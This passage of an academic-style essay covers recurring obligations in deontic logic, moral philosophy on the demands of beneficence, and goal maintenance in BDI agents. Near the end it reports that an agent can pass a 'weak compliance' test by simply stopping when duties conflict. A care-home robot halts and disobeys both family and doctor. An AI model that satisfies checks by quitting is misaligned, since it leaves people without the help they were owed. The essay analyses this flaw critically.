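A solver for DeoTEL has to decide whether a given set of rules has any acceptable trace. Soldà and colleagues prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete. The memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the rules, and the problem is as hard as any other that exponential memory can solve. If the memory doubled with each added rule, for example, thirty more rules would multiply it by about a billion. The result describes the worst case and reflects how much the full logic can express, including problems such as finding a plan that is sure to work even though the agent doesn't know its starting position.

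They also identify a simpler part of the logic that covers all the examples in their paper. It has two main restrictions. What holds today may not depend on what happens tomorrow, which rules out "you may go out today if you will test negative tomorrow". The rules also can't support each other in a circle, as they would if a quarantine and a report were each the only evidence for the other.

Under these restrictions, checking whether the rules allow a trace that breaks some requirement is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially, though the time may still be exponential. A program can translate the problem into ordinary temporal logic without making it much longer, and existing tools can then solve it. An organisation with rules like the quarantine example could therefore reasonably hope to check them automatically if it wrote them within these restrictions.

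The most developed software covers the version of the logic without time. Cabalar and Moar's *deolingo* presents a solver for that version which can also explain its conclusions in ordinary language. In a conflict like Thursday's, where nothing settles whether the act happens, the solver normally indicates only that the rules are unsatisfiable. An optional mode identifies the act that is both obligatory and forbidden, which helps a programmer find the two rules responsible. It would not show that an earlier report could have prevented the conflict, because that requires reasoning about time.

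Cabalar and Moar say their next step is a temporal version based on DeoTEL, and the software's documentation, *Deolingo*, lists an option for temporal reasoning. The version without time is already in use with learning agents. Neufeld and van Berkel (2026), in *Normative Narrator*, use it to supervise a simulated taxi driver that has special duties in an emergency. Their system blocks or penalises actions that break the rules and explains why it allowed one action and not another.

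## The fire alarm and the famine appeal: repeated triggers

An invoice arrives once, but some triggers last for a while or recur. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) considers a rule that people must leave a building within 10 minutes if the alarm rings. Suppose the alarm starts at 12:00 and keeps ringing. At 12:05 it is still ringing, so the deadline seems to be 12:15. At 12:10 the deadline seems to be 12:20. On this reading, no one ever has to leave. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk call this problem deadline shifting.

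They write a norm as a triple (c, φ, ttf), where c is the trigger, φ is the goal, and ttf, the "time-to-fulfill", is how long the agent has. If c is true now and φ isn't, the agent must achieve φ by now + ttf. The alarm rule is (*ringing*, *outside*, 10 minutes), and a shop's duty to send a receipt within a day of payment is (*paid*, *receipt*, 1 day). These deadlines can shift because they are measured from the trigger, whereas a report due on 1 March keeps that deadline however many times someone asks for it.

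The alarm causes trouble partly because *ringing* describes a state, which lasts. If the trigger were the event of the alarm starting to ring, it would happen once and set one deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk prefer the more general form, since a state can also record that an event has happened. They then add two relations between norms to settle what a repeated trigger does:

- **Blocking.** If one norm blocks another, the second creates no new duty while a duty from the first is in force.
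- **Cancelling.** If one norm cancels another, a new duty from the first removes any earlier duty from the second.

A norm can block or cancel itself. The alarm rule should block itself, so that once the alarm has given people a duty to leave, further ringing creates no new duty.

The table applies the rule once a minute to an office worker who stays at a desk while the alarm rings. The duty is assumed to persist after its deadline, like the duty to pay an invoice.

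| Minute | Neither relation | The rule blocks itself | The rule cancels itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | leave by 10 | leave by 10 | leave by 10 |
| 1 | leave by 10, leave by 11 | leave by 10 | leave by 11 |
| 2 | three duties, the last due by 12 | leave by 10 | leave by 12 |
| 9 | ten duties, the last due by 19 | leave by 10 | leave by 19 |
| 11 | twelve duties, one violated | one duty, violated | leave by 21 |
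| 30 | 31 duties, 20 violated | one duty, violated | leave by 40 |

Only the blocking column matches what people mean by the rule. With neither blocking nor cancelling, the worker still has to leave by minute 10, but a single failure to do so produces a new violation every minute. If the rule cancels itself, the worker never counts as late.

A duty blocks the rule from creating another only while it is in force. If the duty to leave ended at its deadline, like the baker's duty to deliver the cake, nothing would block the rule at minute 11, and the ringing would create a new duty to leave by minute 21. Similarly, a worker who gets out in time and then goes back for a coat has a new duty and a full ten minutes to meet it, because leaving ended the first duty.

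### The loudspeaker

Suppose a person announces over a loudspeaker that everyone has to leave within 10 minutes, and repeats the announcement two minutes later. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk think the deadline arguably moves to minute 12. If so, the announcement rule should cancel itself, and moving the deadline is correct here, although it was a mistake for the alarm.

The difference seems to be that the speaker has the authority to set a new time and may have a reason to do so. Continued ringing doesn't slow a fire, but a fire warden may have learned that the fire is under control. The new deadline can also be earlier, as when the warden announces that everyone now has only three minutes. Still, some listeners would take the second announcement as a reminder, in which case the first deadline stands. The two relations can represent either reading, and the rule's writer must choose one.

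If the alarm and the loudspeaker are both in use, the result depends on how their two rules are related. Blocking takes precedence, so a blocked norm can't cancel anything. If the alarm rule blocks the announcement rule, the warden's extra two minutes have no effect on people who already have a duty to leave.

A warden who repeated the announcement every two minutes for ever would create a duty that never fell due. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk mention a teacher who tells children to be back in the classroom within 10 minutes and later renews the instruction. If the teacher kept renewing it, the instruction would mean very little. They therefore require every chain of deadline shifts to end. With this requirement, they prove that an agent who never meets a duty will eventually violate it, provided that norms cancel only themselves. But the requirement is weak, because a million announcements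 at two-minute intervals would satisfy it and postpone the deadline by nearly four years.

Sometimes neither relation is appropriate. A person who has two weeks to pay a €50 fine may receive a second €50 fine before the two weeks end. This person should then have two duties, and the model can record both because it attaches a deadline to each. But if the goal of both duties is "pay €50", one payment ends them both, as it did with the quarantine fines.

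### Why time has to advance

Even with blocking, the worker violates the duty only if minute 10 passes. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk model a course of events as an infinite sequence of states, each with a time attached. At each step, either the state changes or time passes, but not both. They require that time never runs backwards, but this doesn't guarantee that the sequence reaches minute 10. Suppose the times are minutes 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, with each advance covering half the time left before minute 10. A worker in this sequence could answer one more email after each advance, for ever, without violating the duty to leave.

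Hindriks and van Riemsdijk exclude such sequences by requiring that, for any time *t*, the sequence contains a state later than *t*, so only finitely many things can happen in ten minutes. Henzinger attached the same proviso about the progress of time to safety and liveness.

The requirement is easiest to see with a duty that allows no time. In one of their examples, a hotel employee must immediately see to it that the entrance is unlocked when a guest is there. The model allows several changes of state at the same instant, so the employee can still comply after a few steps. The employee violates the duty only when the clock moves, so if it never moved, the employee could never violate even a duty to act immediately.

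### One child and nine million refugees

Moral philosophers have discussed a similar problem for half a century. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) wrote about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and aid so far came to about £65 million.

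Singer assumes that it is bad for people to suffer or die because they have no food, shelter or medical care. Singer's second premise is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A more moderate version requires us to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer illustrates it with the example of walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. You ought to wade in, because muddying your clothes is insignificant compared with the child's death.

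Neither version makes the duty depend on distance or on whether other people could help. A refugee thousands of miles away therefore has the same claim as a neighbour's child, and the duty is no weaker if a crowd is standing round the pond doing nothing. Singer concludes that giving money to famine relief is a duty, and that people who instead buy new clothes to look well dressed are acting wrongly.

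A single rescue is limited in time and in content. A drowning child must be saved within minutes, which sets a deadline, and the duty ends when the child is safely on the bank. Feeding one refugee for a month has similar limits. But the trigger in Singer's principle is a state, namely that someone is in danger and you could help, and in 1971 that was true of nine million people at once. Throwing away an appeal letter doesn't remove the duty, because the trigger is the situation described in the letter.

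Recurring duties aren't always demanding. Mellema and Dignum treat rent as a typical repeated obligation, in which the tenant must act once per deadline. January's payment doesn't reduce what the tenant owes in February, but most tenants can plan for this because they know how much is due and how often. Famine relief has no such schedule, and a donor who has just answered one appeal can answer another a minute later.

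Singer thinks the strong principle is correct and accepts that it requires people to give until giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it would relieve. This would leave them almost as poor as the refugees. The principle also requires them to work full time to relieve suffering. Singer allows some practical limits. People who exhaust themselves become less effective, and a country that gave away 40 per cent of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it gave less in total than if it had given 25 per cent. But these limits are about how to do the most good, so they don't permit people to stop giving just because they would like to.

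The duty does end if the need ends. Singer says that people who give later, knowing how much others have given, are not obliged to give more than is still necessary. His principle therefore has a limit in content, although a donor in 1971 had no prospect of reaching it. It also has a limit in effort, set at the point of comparable sacrifice.

### Judging each demand singly or judging the total

Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, distinguishes two ways of applying a duty to help. Someone taking an iterative approach considers each person in need separately and asks whether helping that person would require too great a sacrifice, while someone taking an aggregative approach considers the total sacrifice involved in helping.

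Suppose it costs £200 to save a life and nobody has to give up more than £5,000 to save one. On the iterative approach, a donor who has spent £5,000 saving 25 people must still save a 26th, because £200 is well below the limit. After saving 500 people for £100,000, the donor must save the 501st. The donor can stop only when losing another £200 would be a grave sacrifice. On an aggregative approach with the same £5,000 limit, the donor can stop after 25.

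Cullity calls the conclusion of the iterative approach the Extreme Demand. It requires people to keep contributing time and money until there are no more lives to save, or until the sacrifice needed to help save one more is large enough, by itself, to excuse them from helping.

Allowing people to give extra weight to their own interests doesn't solve the problem of repeated demands. Someone who counts their own loss as a thousand times more important than a stranger's equal loss may still have to give up £200 to save a stranger's life, and the same calculation applies to each stranger after that.

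Cullity finds this pattern in other parts of morality too. It seems reasonable to accept a small restriction on our freedom if it spares someone else a much greater one. For example, exhaust fumes confine people who are very sensitive to them, and crowded streets keep people who hate crowds indoors. Yet accepting every such restriction would leave us very little freedom. These duties mostly require us to refrain from things, which supports Lichtenberg's view that negative duties can be as intrusive as duties to give aid.

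Cullity gives a good argument for the iterative approach in his 2004 book, *The Moral Demands of Affluence*. Koltonski quotes it at length in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*. A beneficent person helps someone because that person needs help. Having helped other people in the past doesn't reduce this person's need, so it is hard to see how it could excuse a refusal. Cullity concludes that whatever we owe the first person, we also owe "the thousand-and-first person". The reply "but I have already helped someone" contains the same mistake as the model in which one €50 payment settled two fines.

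Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), argues against the iterative approach with a story about Lisa. Hackers are taking $200 from her bank account every five minutes and will continue until she gets to the bank. On the way, she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a child drowning in it, and each rescue takes five minutes. Once she goes into the bank, the remaining children will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

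Each rescue costs Lisa about as much as a ruined set of new clothes, so Singer's principle requires her to continue until she has only the necessities of life, and to do the same again the next day. Timmerman thinks Lisa may stop early at least once, perhaps to go to the theatre, although children will drown as a result. If so, Singer's principle is false. Our confident judgement about the single pond doesn't commit us to the principle, because we implicitly assume that drowning children are rare and that the rescuer hasn't already given up a great deal.

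Some consequentialists would say that Lisa has to carry on, and that our intuitions about her are unreliable. Timmerman replies that our intuitions about the single pond would then be equally unreliable, and Singer uses that case to show that ordinary readers already accept the principle. This is a good reply to Singer's argument, but it doesn't affect anyone who has other grounds for the principle. It also leaves open how many children Lisa must save, though Timmerman is inclined to think it is a great many.

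### Cullity's argument and two replies

Cullity thinks that the iterative approach contradicts its own starting point. The argument has four steps:

1. If it is wrong for you to have something, your interest in having it can't be a good reason for requiring me to help you get it. Nobody has a duty to help a gangster unjam a gun.
2. People's interests in friendships, careers and personal projects do give others duties to help them. In Koltonski's example, you might have to pay the subway fare of someone on the way to an audition at Juilliard. These goods are also a large part of why it benefits people to have their lives saved.
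3. It therefore can't be wrong for other people to pursue these goods, and so it can't be wrong for me to pursue them either.
4. The Extreme Demand implies that it is wrong for me to pursue them, so it conflicts with the judgements about helping that it was based on.

Cullity concludes that we should consider our total loss from helping. I may refuse to go further once that total is large enough that other people could have a duty to help me avoid such a loss. *Requirement*, a chapter of the 2004 book, describes the resulting view as not puritanical but still demanding, and holds that some forms of personal spending remain indefensible.

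Brand-Ballard, in a review of *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, objects to the first step. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river, and you own some of them but stole the rest. It may be wrong, all things considered, for me to retrieve the bag, but your interest in your own diamonds still gives me some reason to help. Similarly, even if a drowning man plans to lead a life that is wrongly selfish under the Extreme Demand, his interest in that life is a reason to save him. Nothing outweighs that reason, because letting him drown wouldn't make anyone more generous. Brand-Ballard thinks Cullity can show at most that we should save the more altruistic of two people when we can save only one.

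The objection works well for rescues but less well for the subway fare. Money spent on the fare could have gone to famine relief, so the Extreme Demand probably does imply that we shouldn't pay it. Cullity can fairly call this a radical change to ordinary morality. But Singer has already asked readers to accept radical changes, and this one may not seem much worse than the others.

Koltonski agrees with Cullity that people have a moral entitlement to live their own lives but denies that it limits the duty to aid. People don't always get what they are entitled to. If institutions leave millions of people in desperate need, they wrong those people and also the affluent, who acquire a duty so demanding that it takes over their lives. On this view, the affluent have a legitimate complaint against the institutions, but it doesn't excuse them from helping.

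### Fair shares

Singer considers a simple argument for a much lower limit. If everyone in similar circumstances gave £5 to the Bengal Relief Fund, there would be enough for the refugees. There is no reason why one person should give more than another in the same circumstances, so nobody has to give more than £5. (To cover the £399 million that was still missing, about 80 million people would have had to give £5 each.)

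Singer replies that the argument proves only that nobody would have to give more than £5 if everyone gave £5. But most people will give nothing, so a donor who gives more than £5 will prevent more suffering.

Liam Murphy defends a version of the fair-share view in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He treats beneficence as a project shared by everyone able to help. Each of us should do our part, but nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone complied. On his view, people who give nothing act wrongly, but their failure doesn't increase what others owe.

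This helps distinguish different kinds of repeated appeal. Suppose a charity sends a second appeal for the same famine because most people ignored the first. On Murphy's view, the second appeal is like an alarm that is still ringing, and someone who has already given a fair share owes nothing more. If a flood then hits another country, the total need increases, and so does everyone's share.

As Brand-Ballard explains, Cullity rejects fair-share views in his 2004 book. He holds that when some people drop out of a shared project, the rest should form a new group and divide the remaining work fairly among themselves. If only one person in a hundred gives, each donor's share of the famine appeal rises from £5 to £500. As more people drop out, a fair share approaches the Extreme Demand.

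In a variation on the pond case, two children are drowning, and you and another adult could each save one, but the other adult walks away. You pull out the nearer child, which is your fair share. Few people would think you could then go home and leave the second child in the water. Murphy is right that the other adult has treated you unfairly, but it isn't obvious why the child should suffer for that unfairness.

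### Latitude

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant treats beneficence as an imperfect duty. It requires people to make the happiness of others one of their ends, but leaves them latitude over what to do for this end and how much. A perfect duty, such as repaying a debt, requires a definite act. Kant also thinks that a rule of promoting other people's happiness at the expense of one's own true needs would conflict with itself if it became a universal law. Each person has to judge what those needs are.

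For Kant, latitude allows us to limit one duty by another, as when someone does less for people in general to look after their parents. It doesn't allow us to make exceptions whenever we like. Readers of Kant disagree about how much freedom this leaves. On a strict reading, I must help unless another duty prevents me, which could be nearly as demanding as Singer's principle. On a more relaxed reading, I can refuse particular requests as long as I help people reasonably often.

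The relaxed reading fits charitable appeals better than it fits the pond. A donor can reasonably choose a hospice this year and famine relief next year, but someone who walks past a drowning child can't defend this by saying that they help people at other times. Latitude also makes it hard to tell when someone has failed in the duty, since they can keep putting off helping, as the smoker puts off quitting.

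Kant and Cullity both argue that unlimited beneficence undermines itself, Kant by considering a universal rule of self-sacrifice. Cullity credits Kant with an earlier use of this kind of argument. According to Brand-Ballard, however, Cullity concludes in his 2004 book that Kant's own argument doesn't defeat the Extreme Demand.

### Can past help block the next demand?

The table shows what a donor who has already given seems to owe on three of these views.

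| What happens next | Singer | Murphy | Cullity |
|---|---|---|---|
| another letter arrives about a need that donors have now met | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| a second appeal goes out because others didn't give | more | nothing beyond the first share | more, until the total cost is too high |
| a new disaster happens | more | a larger share | more, until the total cost is too high |

All three views agree about the first row, where the trigger only appears to have recurred. Singer's view allows no other kind of blocking.

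Blocking is easy to justify for the alarm because nobody loses by it. The ringing at minute 2 signals the same fire as the ringing at minute 0, and the existing duty is enough to get the worker out of the building. But if a donor's past help blocked the next demand, the next person would go without help. The donor also couldn't rely on Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's definition, because it allows only a duty still in force to block another, and the donor has already fulfilled the earlier duty. The donor would need a new rule that lets a fulfilled duty block a later one.

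Past help doesn't seem able to justify that rule by itself, for the reason Cullity gives in favour of the iterative approach. In Brand-Ballard's account, Cullity eventually defends refusal by arguing that people can reasonably adopt a general policy on giving that leaves room for their own friendships and projects. A donor who turns down the next appeal can point to this policy rather than to past help, since the policy would have been reasonable even before the donor had helped anyone.

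It still matters how the donor came to have less money. Two people might have the same income and savings, though one gave £5,000 to famine relief last year and the other lost £5,000 on horse races. On the iterative approach they are in the same position, because each could spare another £200 equally easily. On an aggregative approach, only the first can count the £5,000 towards the limit, because it was spent on helping.

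Any such limit faces a difficult case. Suppose a donor reaches the year's limit in November and walks past a drowning child in December. Few people would accept that the donor may leave the child to drown. We could make an exception for people the donor meets in person, but Cullity and Singer both deny that this kind of closeness matters morally. A better answer relies on Timmerman's observation that drowning children are rare. A policy can limit planned giving and also require donors to rescue any drowning person they come across, because such rescues will hardly ever add much to the total.

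This solution doesn't work for Lisa, or in what Cullity calls "the nightmare scenario", where practically unlimited numbers of people need saving everywhere the donor goes. Cullity thinks that it would be permissible to spend the mornings saving lives and the afternoons having a life of one's own. People in danger in the afternoon need help as much as people in danger in the morning, so no difference between them can justify this policy. Its only justification is what unlimited rescue would do to the rescuer's life, and Koltonski would say that this is a reason to object to the nightmare rather than a reason to stop rescuing people each afternoon.

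None of these views sets an exact limit. Theron Pummer, in a post for Oxford University Press (2022), observes that we must give up an hour to save a life but don't have to give up a decade, and that it is unclear where the line falls. Pummer also distinguishes how much we have to help from when we have to do it. Suppose people must spend about 10 per cent of their lifetime resources on helping strangers, which comes to four years of work in a 40-year working life. Pummer doubts that young adults would have to do nothing but help, eat and sleep until they had reached the 10 per cent.

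The period over which we measure the total therefore matters as much as the percentage. With a lifetime total, someone who gives the whole amount by the age of thirty can refuse every later appeal, while someone who postpones it until retirement may die first. An annual total avoids both problems by making a known amount due each year. But a person who falls ill in December may then get nothing from a donor who would have paid for the same treatment in January.

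## The rover and its battery: when an agent drops a goal

Programmers have to decide in advance when a software agent will stop pursuing a goal, whereas donors can leave open how much giving is enough. Researchers often use the example of a Mars rover that has to visit places without running out of power. Suppose a rover has a battery that holds 100 units, uses one unit per move and can recharge only at its base. Its achievement goal is to reach a site 45 moves away and return to base, and its maintenance goal is to keep the battery above 20 per cent.

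Most of this research uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which describes an agent by its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque base their conditions for dropping a goal on the notion of a persistent goal. Taking only the outward journey, the rover has a persistent goal to be at the site if:

- it has chosen to be at the site later,
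- it believes that it isn't there now, and
- it won't abandon this choice until it believes either that it is there or that it never will be.

The third condition only prevents the rover from giving up too soon, while the rest of the theory makes it give up at the right time. Choosing to be at the site "later" includes not being there now, and an agent in this theory can choose only courses of events that fit its beliefs. Once the rover believes it has arrived, it can no longer choose to arrive later, so the goal ends. The goal ends for the same reason if the rover believes it will never arrive.

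The rover therefore drops its goal once it believes it has achieved it, and has no reason to check its position again. The agent that left groceries at the neighbour's door could always make delivery a little more certain, but in this logic an agent either believes something or doesn't. The designer still has to decide how much evidence is enough for belief, and so whether a 98 per cent estimate counts.

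Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent that gives up only on these two grounds "fanatically committed". The description fits because the definition limits how long the rover pursues the goal but not what it uses up on the way. As long as the rover thinks it can still get there, the persistent goal gives it no reason to turn back.

Cohen and Levesque's other version ties the goal to a reason. Suppose the rover is going to the site because scientists want a rock from it. If the rover comes to believe that they no longer want the rock, it may drop the goal, even though it could still reach the site. The reason can be any condition, so a designer could also use it to limit effort, for example "the trip still looks likely to use less than 90 units". But the rover can drop the goal for this reason only if it believes the condition no longer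 holds, so it keeps going if the message cancelling the trip gets lost.

Munindar Singh found logical inconsistencies in the theory and showed that it permits some absurd scenarios, according to *Intention is commitment with expectation*, a thesis that revises the theory. Later agent programming languages still kept the idea that an agent's beliefs determine when a goal ends.

### Recharging late or refusing the trip

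The battery goal needs a different rule, because charging the battery once doesn't complete it. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, write a maintenance goal as maintain(*k*, *m*, *S*, *F*). Once the context *k* is true, the agent keeps *m* true until it believes either *S* or *F*. They call *S* the success condition, but it is a relief condition, meaning only that the goal has served its purpose, such as when the mission ends. *F* is a failure condition, such as a battery that no longer holds any charge.

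Following earlier work by Simon Duff with Harland and Thangarajah, they describe two ways to pursue such a goal. In reactive maintenance, the rover ignores its battery until it believes the level has fallen to 20 per cent, then adopts an achievement goal to recharge. In proactive maintenance, a look-ahead mechanism checks the rover's plans. If it predicts that the level will fall too far, the rover adopts a preventive goal while the battery is still fine. It might recharge before leaving, or refuse the trip.

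In both cases the maintenance goal is in a "monitoring" state most of the time, in which the agent only watches the condition. The agent works in bursts and stops each time it believes the problem is over. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents a scheduler in which a rover with no sites to visit and no condition to restore takes no action, because waiting is the best way to keep things as they are. A maintenance goal of this kind can last for ever without requiring much effort.

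Wu and colleagues explain that a rover able to predict its consumption need only keep its battery above zero, while a reactive rover, which can't predict it, needs a threshold high enough to get it home from wherever it is when the battery falls to that level. A threshold of 20 units is safe only within 20 moves of the base. On the trip to the site 45 moves away, the battery reaches 20 on the way back, 10 moves from home. The rover gets back to recharge, but it has broken the rule. If the site were 60 moves away, the battery would reach 20 with 40 moves still to go, and the rover would never get home.

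A proactive rover's behaviour depends on how far ahead it looks. The table shows how it behaves on the 90-move round trip, where the battery level would reach 20 on move 80.

| Look-ahead | When the rover detects the problem | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| none | move 80, 10 moves from home | recharge after breaking the rule |
| 10 moves | move 70, 20 moves from home | nothing, as it is already on the shortest way home |
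| 41 moves | move 39, just before the site | turn back and get home with 22 units |
| 80 moves or more | before leaving | refuse the trip |

Every row uses the same rule, but how much it restricts the rover depends heavily on the look-ahead. A look-ahead of 80 moves excludes every site 40 or more moves away, while having no look-ahead excludes none of them in advance. The rover with no look-ahead can visit a site 50 moves away and get home just as the battery runs out. The rover that looks 41 moves ahead is arguably the worst explorer, since it uses 78 units and visits no sites.

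In work that predates their fire alarm rule, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk also use look-ahead, so that maintenance goals restrict which actions an agent may choose. They consider the case where every way of achieving the agent's other goals would break its maintenance goals. The agent may then have to revise its achievement goals, for example by settling for a nearer site.

Looking further ahead isn't always better. Every battery eventually wears out, so a rover that had to keep its battery above 20 per cent for ever, and could predict the whole future, would find that every plan fails, which would not help it choose between them. Harland and colleagues point out that, in practice, look-ahead is neither fully reliable nor unlimited.

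Wu and colleagues compared reactive and proactive maintenance in a simulation. Their rover had a battery of 40 units and moved around a grid of 20 by 20 cells with a depot in the centre. The reactive versions had to keep the battery above 20 units, which is enough to get home from almost anywhere on the grid. The proactive versions had to keep it above the amount needed to get home from the rover's current cell. Every version reached all its sites, whether there was one or as many as fifteen, so the researchers compared their power use. Proactive maintenance used less power than reactive maintenance under the same scheduler. The researchers' own scheduler, which simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing one, used less than the older methods, even with reactive maintenance. However, each move used exactly one unit, which made power use easier to predict than it would be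 on terrain such as sand.

Harland and colleagues think it rational to suspend or abort an achievement goal rather than knowingly let a maintenance goal fail. If the rover has three sites to visit and power for only two, it can drop one. To help it choose, they estimate how complete each goal is from the resources used and the effects achieved, so it can favour a survey that is nearly finished. They build on a proposal by van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith that gives each goal a measure of progress and a minimum value that counts as complete. A rover with a goal to photograph a canyon could then stop at 90 per cent coverage. The minimum value limits how much the agent must achieve, whereas with a persistent goal, that limit depends on how someone words the condition.

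### Goals with several parts

Some goals combine achievement and maintenance. Dastani and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant that books a meeting. With a plain achievement goal, the assistant would stop once the meeting was in everyone's diary and do nothing if someone then became unavailable. Its goal must be both to book the meeting and to keep the participants available until it happens.

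The table applies their goal types to the rover.

| Formula | Rover's goal | When the pursuit ends |
|---|---|---|
| F *p* | reach the site | when the rover believes it is there |
| G *p* | stay upright | never |
| *p* U *q* | keep the arm folded until it reaches the site | when it believes it is there |
| F(*t* ∧ G *p*) | reach the site and transmit from then on | never |
| F(*t* ∧ (*p* U *q*)) | reach the site, then keep the camera still until the photograph is finished | when it believes the photograph is finished |
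| G(*t* → (*p* U *q*)) | whenever a dust storm starts, keep the panels folded until it ends | after each storm, but the goal returns with the next |

Dastani and colleagues translate all six types into two basic goals, one to achieve a condition and one to maintain a condition until an end condition is true. The agent drops the first when it believes the condition is true, and the second when it believes the end condition is true. For a permanent goal, the end condition is a statement that can never be true, so the agent never drops the goal.

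In the fifth type, the agent tries to bring about the trigger *t*, as when the rover has to reach the site before it can take the photograph. In the sixth, the agent waits for *t*. If a designer wrote the storm rule in the fifth form by mistake, the rover would adopt the goal of causing a dust storm.

An agent can also suspend a goal without dropping it. In another of their examples, a robot suspends its goal of reaching a position when its battery is too low. A reactive rover could do the same and resume its journey after recharging.

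Software for scheduling an agent's goals has been slower to use these richer types. According to *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan, 2024), earlier approaches could handle only simple achievement goals and, in some cases, maintenance goals such as a minimum battery level.

### Maintenance owed to someone else

No other agent has a claim on the rover's goals. *Maintenance Commitments and Goals* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2014) adds commitments, which one agent owes to another. In its example, an airline pays an engine manufacturer, and the manufacturer commits to keeping the engine running until the contract expires. A maintenance commitment has a debtor (the manufacturer), a creditor (the airline), a trigger (the payment), a condition to maintain (the engine running) and a discharge condition that ends the commitment (the contract's expiry).

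The manufacturer doesn't violate the commitment as soon as an engine stops. It tries to repair the engine, and if the repair works, the commitment continues. Telang and colleagues therefore reject the formula "always *m*" for maintenance, because it doesn't allow *m* to fail and then become true again. For their basic maintenance goals, Dastani and colleagues instead assume that the condition never becomes false once the agent has adopted the goal. The bank customer's duty to keep a positive balance lies between the two, because a negative balance violates the duty but doesn't end it.

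While the manufacturer is responsible for the engine, the airline can suspend its own goal of keeping it running, and reactivate the goal if the manufacturer violates the commitment. Without this delegation, the airline's duty would last as long as the engine. But the manufacturer violates the commitment if it cancels after the airline has paid, even if it believes the engine is beyond repair.

Telang and colleagues give two rules for a debtor whose attempt at maintenance has failed. The debtor adopts the same goal again under "persist" and cancels the commitment under "give up". Both rules apply in exactly the same circumstances, so an agent's designer still has to decide how many attempts are enough.

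### False beliefs

Suppose the rover's wheels slip in sand. It calculates its position by counting wheel turns, so it believes it is at the site when it is still ten moves short. It drops the goal, as Cohen and Levesque's definition requires. If it later discovers the mistake, the definition doesn't restore the goal, and the rover has to adopt a new one.

Mathematical proofs about agents can have the same gap. Dastani and colleagues prove that an agent using their translation satisfies the original formulas, provided the basic goals work properly. But the traces in these proofs record what the agent believes at each moment, so a rover that believes it is at the site satisfies "at some time, at the site" even if it is somewhere else.

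*On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, deals with the simpler mistake of treating a finished plan as a success. If the plan is complete but the success condition is still false, the agent goes back to planning, so the rover can't drop its goal just because it has made 45 moves. But the rover still relies on its beliefs about where it is, so this doesn't help with the slipping wheels.

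A designer could require two independent position readings before the rover believes it has arrived. This would make mistakes rarer, and the rover would still stop checking after the second reading, whereas a maximiser would take a third.

False beliefs affect commitments too. In Telang and colleagues' framework, the manufacturer starts a repair only when it believes the engine has failed. If only the airline has noticed, the airline has to tell the manufacturer, which may disagree.

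### Maintenance that never gives way

If the charger at the base breaks and can't raise the battery above 15 per cent, the rover's recovery goal fails. Harland and colleagues assume that recovery usually works, so they have the agent try again. With a broken charger, the rover keeps trying to recharge and never leaves for the site. The designer can prevent this with a failure condition that ends the battery goal after, say, one unsuccessful attempt. But a rover that has dropped its battery goal no longer monitors the battery, so it may set out with 15 units and get stranded. Suspending the journey and asking for help would be safer, if the designer has provided for it.

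Two goals can also conflict without either failing. Suppose a cautious designer makes the rover return whenever its battery falls to 50 per cent, and the site is 60 moves away. The rover drives 50 moves, turns back, recharges and sets out again, and may repeat this for ever. The battery goal succeeds every time. Reaching the site remains a persistent goal because the rover never comes to believe that the site is out of reach. A look-ahead of 50 moves would reveal the problem before the rover left, and a rule to give up after three interruptions would end the loop.

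Telang and colleagues hold that two agents that follow one of their patterns will eventually satisfy their commitments or end them in some other way. But they assume that failure and repair don't repeat endlessly, so the result doesn't cover a rover like this one.

### Complying by stopping

An agent can also avoid breaking a rule by shutting down. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes agents that have to follow new norms while they are running. At each step, the agent takes an action it would have chosen anyway, if one complies with the norms. Otherwise it takes any other action that complies, and if there isn't one, it stops.

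They define weak compliance by judging every step except the stops. They prove that every agent run in this way weakly complies with every set of norms, so an agent can pass the test by quitting whenever a duty becomes difficult. Their example is a robot in a care home. The patient's family has told it to leave the room as soon as they come in, and a doctor has told it to hold a device as soon as it is asked. The family arrives just as the doctor asks for help. The robot can't both leave and hold the device, so it stops. It is weakly compliant, although both the family and the doctor would say it had disobeyed them.

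The robot fails the test of strong compliance, which also counts the stops. Some sets of norms make strong compliance impossible for any agent, and others allow it only if the agent avoids certain situations. Suppose the rover must head for its base at the next step if the battery is at 20 per cent, and must not drive at the next step if it is dark. If the battery reaches 20 per cent after nightfall, no action complies with both rules. A rover that looked far enough ahead would have started home earlier. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues chose a method that considers only the current step because it needs less computation, and they accept that it can't always prevent such conflicts.

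They also distinguish stopping from waiting. Waiting is an action that leaves the world as it is, and it counts as compliant if the norms allow it. Any agent can therefore strongly comply with norms that only prohibit actions. Compliance is harder to guarantee when norms require actions. It is enough that the agent can always perform the required action when the norm applies, and that no two norms require different actions at once.

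Any agent can also strongly comply with norms of the form "do this before that". In an example from van Riemsdijk and colleagues, a rescue robot that enters a room must message the other robots before it leaves. The robot can comply by staying in the room forever without sending anything, like the driver who never turns. They acknowledge this, but their language leaves out norms that require something to happen "sometime".

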